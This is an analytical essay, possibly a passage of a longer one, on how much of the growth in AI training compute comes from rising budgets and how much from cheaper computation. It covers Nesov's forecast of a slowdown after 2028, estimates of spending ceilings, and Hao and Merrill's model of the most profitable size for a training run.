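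Lower-precision arithmetic probably fills part of the gap to 4.4× a year. A FLOP count treats 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally, so a developer who switches from 32-bit to 16-bit gets many more FLOP from the same chip at the same price. Rates based on 32-bit speed leave this gain out, as Cottier and colleagues say of their own depreciation rate. An eightfold gain spread over the eight years of their sample comes to 1.3× a year, which is nearly the whole gap. The true contribution must be smaller, since not every early run used 32-bit numbers on ordinary units and the newest chips have changed formats again. Epoch AI's physical split of compute growth shows a trace of the jump, with the speed of chips in frontier runs growing 1.6× a year if the series starts in 2017 and 1.4× if it starts in 2018.

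Better use of the chips may also explain part of the gap. *Trends in machine learning hardware* cites a range of 20% to 70% of peak speed for training runs, so there was room to improve. The weak measured trend of 1.1× a year (1.0–1.2×) would account for about 7% of compute growth. Together with the format change, it could close the gap to 4.4×. After utilisation, a factor of 1.23× a year remains to be explained, or about fivefold over eight years.

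The gap could also be partly an artefact of how Cottier and colleagues priced Google's chips. Without the models Google trained on them, spending grew 3.0× a year, which multiplied by 1.35 gives 4.05×, almost the 4.2× measured for frontier models. That would leave little room for any gain from lower precision, which these models surely had, so the near-match is partly luck. Still, changing the sample affects the result as much as any of the technical explanations would.

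### The same models on both sides

Comparing the cost and compute of the same models avoids mismatched samples, and the identity then holds exactly. Epoch AI's table of training costs allows this comparison for the record holders.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Amortised cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million |

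From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute grew 68-fold and its cost grew 20-fold. FLOP per dollar therefore rose 3.4-fold, or about 1.5× a year, and higher spending accounted for 71% of the growth in compute on a log scale (ln 20 ÷ ln 68). From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute grew 24-fold and cost grew 12.5-fold, so FLOP per dollar rose 1.9-fold, or about 1.3× a year, and the spending share was 80%.

The costs in the table are rounded to one significant figure, so the shares are approximate. "$2 million" could mean anything from $1.5 million to $2.5 million, and "$40 million" anything from $35 million to $45 million. Rounding alone means the first share could be anywhere from 63% to 81%. The second could be anywhere from 75% to 83%, using Epoch AI's more exact figure of $490 million for Grok 4.

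The estimates may be off by a factor of three or four, which matters more. If GPT-4 really cost $120 million, spending's share would be 97% from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 45% from GPT-4 to Grok 4. An error in GPT-4's cost pushes these two shares in opposite directions, but comparing GPT-3 directly with Grok 4 avoids it. Over those five years, compute grew about 1,600-fold and training cost grew 250-fold, which puts spending's share at 75%.

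That figure still depends on the estimated cost of Grok 4. The older depreciation formula puts Grok 4 at five to nine times the cost of GPT-4, which lowers the second pair's spending share from 80% to between 51% and 69%, and the share for the whole span from 75% to between 62% and 70%. The apparent rise in the spending share from one pair to the next may therefore come entirely from a change of method.

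A comparison over a longer period gives much the same result. GNMT, Google's translation system of 2016, cost about $200,000 for 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Between GNMT and Grok 4, cost grew 2.4× a year, the same rate as in the main study, but compute grew 3.6× a year rather than 4.4×. Spending's share of compute growth is 70%, and FLOP per dollar rose about 1.5× a year. Two models chosen because they are at the ends of the table are weak evidence, but the unexplained part of the growth is much smaller here than when the cost and compute growth rates come from different sets of models.

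The sales data behind the 1.49× offer another check, since Epoch AI lists both dollars and performance for the same chips. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion in 2025 dollars, and the performance bought rose 40-fold. The spending share for the whole market is 75%. It was 97% up to mid-2024, while buyers were ordering more of the same chips, and 48% from then on, as they switched to Blackwell. Although these chips also run finished models and reach training runs months after the sale, the result shows how much the share can swing within three years. A figure for one short period is therefore weak evidence of the trend.

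Price-performance has grown slightly more slowly when measured for whole clusters, including networking. According to Epoch AI, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9× a year. Price-performance therefore rose 1.3× a year, and spending accounted for 70% of the growth in performance.

### How low the share could be

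If spending grew only 2.0× a year, the low end of the interval around the 2.4× estimate, while compute grew 5×, the spending share would be 43%. An older version of the dashboard, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2024), had compute growing 4–5× and costs 2–3× a year, so the share could lie anywhere from 43% to 79%.

For spending's share to be 43%, FLOP per dollar would have to have grown 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months. The top of the interval around Epoch AI's newest estimate is 1.66×, and even Huang's law, which mixes formats, gives only 2.4×. To make up the difference, format changes and utilisation would need to have contributed about twice as much as the estimates above suggest. More likely, the spending and compute growth rates shouldn't be combined. The 2.0× for spending describes models up to 2023, while the 5× for compute describes the largest language models since 2020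 and has an interval of 4× to 6×, according to Epoch AI. If spending grew 2.0× a year and compute grew 4.2×, the rate for frontier models, spending's share would be 48%. FLOP per dollar would then have to have grown 2.1× a year, which is still more than anyone has measured.

Spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute only if it grows faster than the square root of compute growth, which is 2.24× a year when compute grows 5× and 2.05× when compute grows 4.2×. The central estimate of 2.4× is slightly above both thresholds, but the lower end of its interval is below both. Spending can still be the largest single factor when it grows more slowly. If budgets grow 2.0× a year and compute grows 5×, spending accounts for 43% of the growth, price-performance growth of 1.35× accounts for 19%, and the remaining 38% is unexplained. In that case, better chips alone would overtake spending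 only if price-performance grew faster than 2.0× a year.

The weaker claim is the one that has entered policy advice. In January 2025, a panel of scientists whom governments had asked to assess AI safety reported that compute for notable models was growing about 4× a year, while the computation a dollar buys was growing only 1.35× a year. It concluded that investment in a larger stock of chips had been the "primary driver" of the growth, ahead of improvements in the chips. The panel attributed to investment all the growth that the gain in computation per dollar didn't explain, so its two rates imply a spending share of 78%. The direct cost estimates put the share closer to 60%, which would still support calling investment the primary driver.

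Developers can gain only once from switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers or from raising utilisation towards its ceiling. If those gains are mostly used up, keeping compute growing at 4.4× a year while price-performance improves 1.35× to 1.49× a year would require budgets to grow 3.0× to 3.3× a year, well above the 2.4× of the past decade.

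## The view that spending growth must end soon

If most of the growth in training compute comes from larger budgets, that growth can last only as long as budgets keep growing. Companies can spend only what they earn or raise from others, and total investment is limited by what the economy produces. On this view, compute grows four- or fivefold a year until training takes up a large share of what companies or economies can afford, and then grows only as fast as price-performance, at 1.3× to 1.5× a year.

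The argument assumes only that AI will not raise incomes as fast as developers raise their budgets. Spending growth would end sooner if AI also disappointed investors. The international panel that called investment the "primary driver" of compute growth in 2025 warned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that if large investments fail to produce revenue, companies may cut them sharply, and the fivefold annual growth would slow substantially.

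### Nesov's calculation

*Slowdown After 2028*, a post by Vladimir Nesov (2025) on the discussion forum LessWrong, works out the argument for the largest training systems. Its prices are the capital costs of the whole site, including the building, power, cooling and machines.

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP per second) | Price of the system | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
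| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7 × 10^18 | | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | On trend | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | On trend | | $770 billion | |

The 2024 system cost about $45,000 per 10^15 operations per second, and the 2026 system costs about $22,000. Computation per dollar therefore grew 1.42× a year, close to the usual estimates for chips, while the price of the whole system grew 2.35× a year. On a log scale, spending accounts for 71% of the gain in speed between the two systems, almost the same share as in Epoch AI's data on supercomputers.

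Nesov considers $140 billion in 2028 "borderline plausible" and thinks a $770 billion system in 2030 probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then. Nesov has also used a wider range for 2026, $22–35 billion, which puts the trend at about $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030 and leads to the same conclusion.

Training systems became an average of 3.55× faster each year from 2022 to 2026. Once funding stops rising, they speed up by only 1.4× a year, as computation gets cheaper. At the earlier rate, they would become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4× a year, the next 2,000-fold gain would take 22 years, until around 2050.

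A reader objected in the comments that this estimate assumes fixed profit margins for chip makers, which would shrink if demand stopped growing. The reader instead counted physical output, with chip production growing 1.3× a year and performance per unit of chip area growing 1.2×, for a combined 1.56× a year. Nesov replied that removing the whole margin would cut the price of a system by at most about 62%, saving less than three years.

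Nesov accepted that companies get richer. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, while hyperscalers in 2025 could each afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If budgets grow by a similar factor again by 2050, the leading AI companies could spend about $420 billion a year (three times $140 billion), and two years of that, or $840 billion, could go into a training system. That is six times the cost of the 2028 system, which moves the date from 2050 to about 2045. Both sides settled on compute growth of roughly 1.55× a year, with 1.1× from budgets and 1.4× from price-performance. Nesov thinks a slump in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base, is more likely than smooth growth.

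Another reader pointed out a possible error in the opposite direction. Chip makers pay for research out of sales, so if sales level off, price-performance may stop improving too. Nesov answered that research paid for during the boom would take many years to reach the market. Neither had data on this, so the 2045 date is only as reliable as the assumption that computation keeps getting 1.4× cheaper every year for two decades.

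The post also makes two claims about what the extra compute would achieve, though its budget arithmetic doesn't depend on either. One is that natural text will run short, so the second 2,000-fold increase would improve models less than the first. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP could use 1,400 trillion tokens if the model activates only a small part of its network at a time, while the largest datasets that developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion. The other is that training models to reason might only bring out abilities they already have. This claim now looks weaker. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

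So far the hardware has kept to Nesov's trend. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, somewhat more than the 1.1 million that the table implies for 2026. Staying on the trend looks harder in 2028, when it would take a system equal to 15 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January of that year. Developers could close part of the gap by building more after January or by spreading a training run over several sites. But Nesov doubted in 2025 that the 2028 systems would arrive on time, because too few companies were talking about sites of the necessary size.

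### What a flat budget does to compute

At the current rate of 5× a year, training compute grows tenfold in 1.4 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 5). If budgets stayed flat, it would grow 1.4× a year and take 6.8 years to grow tenfold. Ten years of flat budgets would multiply compute by 29, roughly what developers now gain in two years.

Budgets may slow down without stopping, so the table gives several rates. It assumes that price-performance improves 1.4× a year throughout.

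| Budget growth per year | Compute growth per year | Time for a 10-fold gain | Time for a 2,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 4.9× | 1.4 years | 5 years |
| 2.4× | 3.4× | 1.9 years | 6 years |
| 1.5× | 2.1× | 3.1 years | 10 years |
| 1.1× | 1.5× | 5.3 years | 18 years |
| None | 1.4× | 6.8 years | 23 years |

The spending share measures how much growth would disappear if budgets stopped rising. If spending accounts for 78% of fivefold annual growth on a log scale, a flat budget would leave growth of 1.4× a year. The lowest central estimate, 59% of 4.4× growth, would leave 1.8× a year, but much of that remainder probably came from one-time gains such as lower-precision arithmetic. The uncertainty about the spending share therefore matters much less for the years after spending reaches its ceiling than for the years before.

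OpenAI's own plans imply a slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converted press reports of the company's projected compute spending up to 2030 into FLOP, and found that compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

They then estimated how much this would delay progress in the "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a software task, in hours of human work, an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In their model, it depends on training compute and on better algorithms, which in turn depend on the compute used for experiments. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon in the model. Under OpenAI's projection, agents would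 manage month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend suggests.

The dates are illustrative. Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on two families of language models, each trained the same way at several sizes. Horizons rose with compute roughly as the model predicts but flattened slightly for the largest sizes. The model also assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, limits progress in algorithms, so in the model AI systems cannot speed up research enough to make up for scarce compute. OpenAI's plans have also grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the company expects its data centres' power capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5× a year, only a little slower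 than the 3× of the previous two years.

### How high the ceiling is

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, placed the ceiling higher than Nesov did. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in the series *Situational Awareness*, he expected clusters costing $100 billion or $1 trillion by the end of the decade and called that roughly the feasible limit for large companies and as a fraction of GDP. After that, spending could grow only with the economy, at about 2% a year. Nesov reasoned that a technology company earns about $100 billion a year by selling something "mildly useful" to the whole world, which could support a $200 billion project every two years, including $140 billion of computing hardware.

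If the price of the largest system rises 2.35× a year, it would reach a ceiling of $1 trillion only 2.3 years after a ceiling of $140 billion. At that rate, even a tenfold error in the ceiling moves the date by only 2.7 years, so people who disagree widely about what AI is worth can still expect spending growth to slow at about the same time.

The money investors have available may also limit spending growth. Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, extrapolated the growth in capital raised by three developers: 2.2× a year for OpenAI, 3.5× for Anthropic and 3.3× for xAI. At these rates, the three would have raised about $780 billion by July 2027, more than 60% of US venture capital under management. By July 2030 the total would be about $23 trillion, compared with $14 trillion in all sovereign wealth funds. By July 2033 it would exceed the world's total wealth of about $500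 trillion.

Venture capital does not limit spending, since AI companies had already turned to lenders and sovereign funds by 2025. Money raised is also only a rough guide to training budgets, because some of it pays for serving customers. Still, larger pools of money would sustain the growth only briefly. In the extrapolation, the amount raised goes from most of US venture capital to more than the world's wealth in six years.

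At least one past investment boom took a larger share of a national economy than AI is expected to take in 2026. Aschenbrenner's *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* gives several precedents. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of US GDP in their peak years. Private investment in British railways between 1841 and 1850 totalled about 40% of a year's GDP, or 4% a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, equal to almost 1% of world output or 3% of US GDP. Some of that money is spent outside the United States, so the 3% overstates AI's share of the US economy, but the share is already well above Apollo's. AI investment is also about twice what Aschenbrenner had projected for 2026.

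Epoch AI calculates the spending needed once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's AI chips and their compute can grow only as fast as total chip production. If price-performance improves 1.4× a year, total capex would have to grow about 2.9× a year to keep their compute growing 4× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would reach $2.9 trillion in 2028, $8 trillion in 2029 and $23 trillion in 2030, a fifth of today's world output. Hyperscalers have lately raised their capex by about 70% a year, and capex already takes up most of their operating profits.

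Budget growth may also slow well before budgets reach any ceiling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors won't commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once when returns are uncertain. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one. Each tenfold step also takes about a year longer to build than the last. At its mid-2025 growth rate, OpenAI's stock of computing hardware would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the longer waits would push this to about 2035. The size of the delay is a guess, and Epoch AI allows that each step might add four months instead of eight or twelve, but slower feedback would spread the slowdown over several years instead of stopping growth suddenly.

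### The cost of a run in 2030

All of these ceilings apply to capital, either the price of a cluster or the money raised to build it, while the 2.4× and 3.5× rates apply to the amortised cost of a single run. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in mid-2025. Five more years of growth would bring the largest run to about $40 billion at 2.4× a year and about $260 billion at 3.5×.

The starting cost adds less uncertainty than the growth rate. With the older depreciation formula, Grok 4 cost roughly $200–380 million, so at 2.4× growth a year the largest run of 2030 would cost $16–30 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a cost of $1–10 billion for the next generation of models, and the 2.4× trend would pass the top of that range at the end of 2028.

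The kind of cluster such a run needs depends on how long the run lasts. If the cluster's price is written off evenly over four years, as in the worked example, a three-month run uses up a sixteenth of it and a nine-month run uses up three sixteenths.

| | Costs grow 2.4× a year | Costs grow 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the largest run in 2030 | $40 billion | $260 billion |
| Price of the cluster, for a three-month run | $640 billion | $4.2 trillion |
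| Price of the cluster, for a nine-month run | $210 billion | $1.4 trillion |

The $40 billion run and Nesov's $770 billion system are therefore roughly the same forecast. If a developer used that system for the three and a half months that Nesov assumes, the run's share of the price would be about $56 billion. A developer with annual revenue in the hundreds of billions could pay $40 billion for a model, but someone has to finance the cluster first. Aschenbrenner makes the same point about the common $100 million figure for GPT-4, which counts only rent. Nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, so the relevant cost is that of building it.

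After the training run, the cluster can serve customers or run experiments for the rest of its life, so the developer doesn't have to earn back its whole price from one model. Even so, the 3.5× rate is very hard to sustain until 2030. With three-month runs, one cluster would then cost more than four times this year's global AI capex.

### What would only delay the slowdown

Developers have several ways to keep training compute growing after their total spending levels off, but most work only once. If a change multiplies the compute of the largest run by some factor, it replaces budget growth for a number of years equal to the logarithm of that factor divided by the logarithm of the factor by which budgets had been growing each year.

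The best-known way to keep training compute growing without larger budgets is to give final runs a larger share of the compute developers already have. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. A developer that raised this share from a tenth to half could make its largest run five times larger on the same total budget, which would replace 1.8 years of budget growth at 2.4× a year or 1.3 years at 3.5×. Epoch AI similarly thinks developers could keep training compute growing 5× a year for another one or two years this way. But they would run fewer experiments, which would slow algorithmic progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this slowdown eventually makes AI systems less capable than they would otherwise be.

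If the limit is on the price of the cluster, developers can also increase compute by training for longer. Extending a run from three and a half months to nine multiplies compute by 2.6 on the same machines, though at a higher amortised cost. On current trends, developers would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, although Epoch AI gives a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have already contributed to the fivefold growth, so developers may have no room left to extend them by the time budgets level off.

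Cheaper chips would have a similar effect. If competition eliminated the whole margin that Nesov estimated, each dollar would buy 2.6 times as much hardware. Nesov points out that this wouldn't increase the money available. It would put more compute into the last of the rapidly growing systems and, if it happened soon, sharpen the contrast with the following decades.

| One-time change | Gain in compute | Budget growth it replaces, at 2.4× a year | At 3.5× a year |
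|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs go from 10% to 50% of research compute | 5× | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |
| Runs lengthen from 3.5 to 9 months | 2.6× | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Sellers' margins on chips disappear | 2.6× | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| All three | 34× | 4.0 years | 2.8 years |

Even together, and with generous assumptions, these changes put the slowdown off by three or four years.

Companies or governments could also pool their money. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that combining US developers' compute under one organisation would bring training-run growth forward by about a year. A full national project could reach 3 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 instead of the end of the decade, while spending a smaller share of GDP than NASA did during Apollo. Pooling would make the largest affordable run possible sooner, but it would not increase the growth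 rate after that.

The objection that flat capex still adds to the stock of chips is correct, and it means that growth in computing power would slow gradually. After years of fast growth, most chips in use are new, so few wear out in the following years and each year's purchases enlarge the stock. If spending on chips grew 1.7× a year and then stopped growing, while price-performance kept improving 1.4× a year and each chip lasted five years, growth in the stock of computing power would slow from 2.4× a year to 1.8× in the first flat year, 1.6× in the second, 1.5× in the third and 1.4× in the fifth. After four years the stock would be 6.4 times as large, compared with 3.8 times from price-performance alone.

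Companies also commit money years before the chips start work, which adds a further lag. Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that past investment has already "baked in" a lot of compute growth, so a cut in capex might take a couple of years to have an effect. One of Nesov's readers expected a similar lag in AI progress, which would become obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032 if compute slowed greatly by 2029. Both effects make the slowdown gradual, hard to date and probably hard to recognise at first. But the stock still ends up growing at the same 1.4× a year. A larger stock also helps research and customers more than it helps the largest run, which works best on one big system of the newest chips.

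### What would lift the ceiling

Nesov's argument makes an exception for a commercial success large enough to raise the amount of money available. If AI gets much better, the relevant market shifts from the income of today's technology companies to a part of the world's wages, which are worth tens of trillions of dollars a year.

At Nesov's ratio, $100 billion of yearly income supports a $140 billion system every two years, so a $770 billion system in 2030 would need about $550 billion a year. If white-collar workers worldwide earn between $10 trillion and $30 trillion a year, that is a few per cent of their earnings. Such an income would be large for a single company, but not absurd given that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly reached almost $45 billion by May 2026.

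A single success on this scale would sustain spending growth for only a limited time. At the same rate of growth, the system of 2032 would cost about $4 trillion and require a yearly income of $3 trillion, and two years later both figures would be more than five times higher. For spending to keep growing at today's rate through the 2030s, AI would have to keep multiplying its developers' income and, before long, the output of the whole economy. Epoch AI reaches the same condition by looking at total capex, and concludes that compute scaling can't continue "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

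The dates of 2045 and 2050 apply if no transformative advance arrives before then. Many people in the industry expect such an advance, and Nesov takes the possibility seriously too. Nesov doesn't particularly expect to go that long without one, but can't confidently rule it out.

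## The view that better technology justifies the spending

In the ceiling argument, budgets and technology are separate sources of growth, but on a rival view, budgets have risen because technology improved. A dollar of training now produces a more valuable model than it did a few years ago, which gives developers a reason to spend more. If this view is right, the spending share understates technology's role, because it includes budget growth that better technology caused.

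Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that better technology justifies the spending in a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*. He says that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that these gains are predictable. He adds that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He also calls the value of linear increases in intelligence "super-exponential", and so sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

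Whether larger runs justify their cost depends on how quickly intelligence grows with resources and how quickly value grows with intelligence. Suppose that every tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. If each unit multiplies the value of the model by ten, value rises in proportion to resources and a dollar earns the same return at any scale. If each unit multiplies value by only three, returns per dollar fall as runs grow, and at some size another dollar no longer pays for itself. If each unit multiplies value by more than ten, larger runs earn more per dollar than smaller ones, and a shortage of money is a developer's only reason to stop. Altman's third claim implies that AI is in the last case, or eventually will be. He gives no measurements to support this, and his company depends on continued investment.

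The falling price of running a finished model affects training budgets less directly. Altman cites the price per token, which dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Lower prices bring in more customers, and a developer can spread the cost of one training run over all of them.

### A developer that maximises profit

In their 2026 paper, *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill calculate how large a training run would earn the most profit for a hypothetical company that trains one language model and sells access to it.

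Hao and Merrill set the quality of a model, q, equal to the smaller of a·n^α and b·d^β, where n is the number of parameters and d is the number of tokens in the training data. Increasing only one input is therefore wasteful. The factors a and b represent algorithmic progress, which lets a developer get the same quality from fewer parameters or less data. Published estimates of α and β range from 0.18 to 0.37 and are close to each other, so Hao and Merrill use 0.3 for both. With equal exponents, the best plan keeps data in a fixed proportion to parameters, d = ρn.

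By the rule of thumb from the first section, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a run needs 6ρn² FLOP. Compute rises with the square of n and quality with the 0.3 power of n, so ten times the compute multiplies quality by only 1.4. If E is the number of FLOP per dollar, the run costs 6ρn²/E dollars, and serving one token to a customer costs 2n/E dollars.

Each customer has a quality threshold below which the model is of no use to them, and demand f(q) adds up the customers whose thresholds the model has passed. The exponent γ sets how quickly the gain in new customers shrinks as quality rises. At γ = −1, each further unit of quality adds as much demand as the last. At γ = 0, demand grows with the logarithm of quality, and above zero it levels off at a ceiling. If quality doubles from 10 to 20, demand rises 2.1-fold at γ = −1, 1.3-fold at γ = 0 and by only 6% at γ =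 1. Hao and Merrill take γ = 0 as a reasonable default, with considerable uncertainty. They take −1 as the most generous case, on the standard economic assumption that returns to quality don't increase.

The company's profit is then

profit = (ω f(q) − 2n/E)² ÷ 4δ − 6ρn²/E

where ω is how much customers will pay for quality and δ is how far the price must drop to sell one more unit. The first term is income after serving costs. It is squared because a better model sells both at a higher price and to more people.

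This problem has no simple solution, so Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on how fast the best run can grow as compute gets cheaper. At γ = 0, the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens each rise at most in proportion to E, so training compute, their product, rises at most with E². Dividing by E, the FLOP per dollar, gives the budget in dollars, which rises at most in proportion to E. At γ = −1, the budget can rise at most with E to the power 1.86.

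### The accounting share and the causal share

Suppose that chips start to deliver twice as much compute per dollar, and the company responds by doubling its budget. It now trains with four times the compute. The logarithmic split from the first section attributes half of this growth to spending. But the budget would not have grown without the better chips, so better technology caused all of the growth.

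The gap between the two shares depends on how strongly budgets respond to better technology. The table covers four strengths of response, using Hao and Merrill's growth rates of 5× a year for compute and 1.37× a year for FLOP per dollar, which imply that budgets grow 3.65× a year.

| Budget increase for each 1% gain in FLOP per dollar | Budget growth that cheaper compute causes | Share of compute growth due to cheaper compute | Share left to other causes of spending |
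|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5% | 1.17× | 29% | 71% |
| 1% | 1.37× | 39% | 61% |
| 1.86% | 1.79× | 56% | 44% |

The first row shows the accounting split, which assumes that budgets do not respond to cheaper compute. A one-for-one response doubles the share of growth attributed to cheaper compute, but most of the growth still comes from budgets that rose for some other reason. Cheaper compute accounts for more than half of the growth only under the strongest response in Hao and Merrill's range.

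The timing of chip sales is also evidence against cheap hardware as the main trigger. The sales data in the third section showed that spending on AI chips rose steeply up to mid-2024 while performance per dollar hardly improved. If technology explains most of the growth in budgets, the improvement must have come from better algorithms as well as hardware.

### Dollars compared with FLOP

Hao and Merrill include algorithms in their test. They use the figure on Epoch AI's dashboard, a 3× improvement in algorithmic efficiency per year, and split the gain evenly between parameters and data. At γ = 0, their limit on the budget is proportional to a²E, which grows 3 × 1.37 = 4.11× a year. At γ = −1, they calculate that the limit grows 7.59× a year. (With α = 0.3, their formula gives 8.6×, but the difference is not important.) They compare these limits with the observed growth of 5× a year and conclude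 that developers are raising their spending too fast under the default assumption. Spending would be within the limit only if γ were −0.77 or lower.

The comparison mixes two units. The limits apply to growth in dollars, because the model's training cost is FLOP divided by FLOP per dollar, while the 5× is growth in FLOP. Published estimates put the growth in developers' spending at 2.4× to 3.5× a year, and Hao and Merrill's own rates imply 3.65×, all below the limit of 4.11×. Multiplying that limit by the 1.37× annual growth in FLOP per dollar gives a limit of 5.6× a year in FLOP, which is above the observed 5×. When both sides are in the same unit, Hao and Merrill's assumptions don't show that spending is growing too fast.

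Hao and Merrill also test the case in which chips stop improving, as the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued in 2025 they would. With FLOP per dollar constant, the limits fall to 3× a year at γ = 0 and 4.66× at γ = −1, and they again find 5× too high. Actual spending growth would be below both limits if it were 2.4× a year, and between them if it were 3.5×. Their conclusion does hold for compute, though, because with constant FLOP per dollar, developers could keep compute growing 5× a year only by raising budgets 5× a year, which exceeds both limits.

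### The limit and the best budget

Staying under the upper limit of 4.11× a year doesn't show that spending is optimal, because the best budget could grow 4× a year or hardly at all within that limit. The limit at γ = 0 may also be far too high. The paper's separate formula for other values of γ gives only about 1.4× a year when γ is just below zero, even though customers value extra quality slightly more in that case.

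One can get a sharper answer from the profit equation. As compute gets cheaper, serving costs shrink relative to the price customers pay, which leaves income on one side and the cost of training on the other. At γ = 0, the profit is then greatest when

training budget = α ω² ln(q) ÷ 4δ

so the best budget rises with the logarithm of quality, and quality itself rises slowly with compute. Take a model with a trillion parameters and set a to 1, which makes ln(q) about 8.3. If compute became a hundred times cheaper, ln(q) would rise by about 0.7 and the best budget by about 8%. The company would train a much larger model, but it would pay for it almost entirely out of the lower price.

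Budgets rise more with FLOP per dollar when demand flattens less. For high-quality models with γ between −1 and 0, income rises as compute to the power α|γ|. At γ = −1, that power is 0.3, so ten times the compute doubles the company's income. The best budget then rises as FLOP per dollar to the power α|γ| ÷ (1 − α|γ|), which is 0.43 at γ = −1. This is less than a quarter of the 1.86 in the published limit.

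The algorithmic gain also needs a correction. A 3× improvement in algorithmic efficiency means that a developer needs a third of the compute for the same quality. Hao and Merrill treat this in their formulas as a tripling of the product of a and b. But quality rises with only the 0.3 power of each input, so needing a third of the compute raises that product by just 3^0.3, or 1.39×. This correction lowers the limit at γ = 0 from 4.11× to 1.9× a year, which is below every estimate of spending growth.

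| Growth of the training budget per year | γ = 0 | γ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and Merrill's upper limit | 4.11× | 7.59× |
| Their limit if chips stop improving | 3× | 4.66× |
| Their limit with algorithmic gains counted as savings in compute | 1.9× | 2.9× |
| Growth of the most profitable budget | Almost none | 1.8× |

The last row comes from the profit equation. For γ = −1, the equation combines the gains from chips (1.37× a year) and algorithms (3× a year) into an effective FLOP per dollar that grows 4.11× a year, which justifies budget growth of 4.11^0.43 = 1.8× a year. Measured budgets have grown 2.4× to 3.5× a year. Comparing like with like overturns the paper's argument that spending is growing too fast, but solving the model leads to much the same conclusion. Better technology justifies some growth in budgets, but less than has occurred, even in the most generous case that Hao and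 Merrill consider.

One assumption that could close the gap is that the market grows for reasons other than quality. The model holds ω, customers' willingness to pay, constant, but people and companies have been learning to use AI. The best budget rises with the square of ω, so at γ = 0 willingness to pay would have to grow 1.5× to 1.9× a year, which is not implausible for a new product. Another possible assumption is that developers started far below the best budget. Their spending could then grow faster than the best budget for years, and would slow once it caught up.

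The remaining assumption, which is close to Altman's, is that γ is about −1.3 to −1.6. Each step in quality would then bring in more demand than the one before, and the most profitable budget would grow 2.4× to 3.5× a year. Hao and Merrill call such values unconventional, but allow them for anyone who thinks AI will transform the economy in a way that other technologies have not. Read strictly, Altman's claim means that a dollar's return never falls with scale. That would require γ to be below about −3.3, and the model would then have no most profitable budget.

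### Spending ahead of automation

Demand of this kind can arise if AI replaces labour. In *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy built at Epoch AI, investment depends on the expected gains from automation. A planner in the model divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research into better hardware and algorithms, to maximise the total value of consumption over time. Investment buys "effective compute", which is FLOP adjusted for better algorithms. Some of this compute goes into training, which widens the set of tasks AI can do, and the rest runs the trained models as digital workers. The additional output helps pay for further investment.

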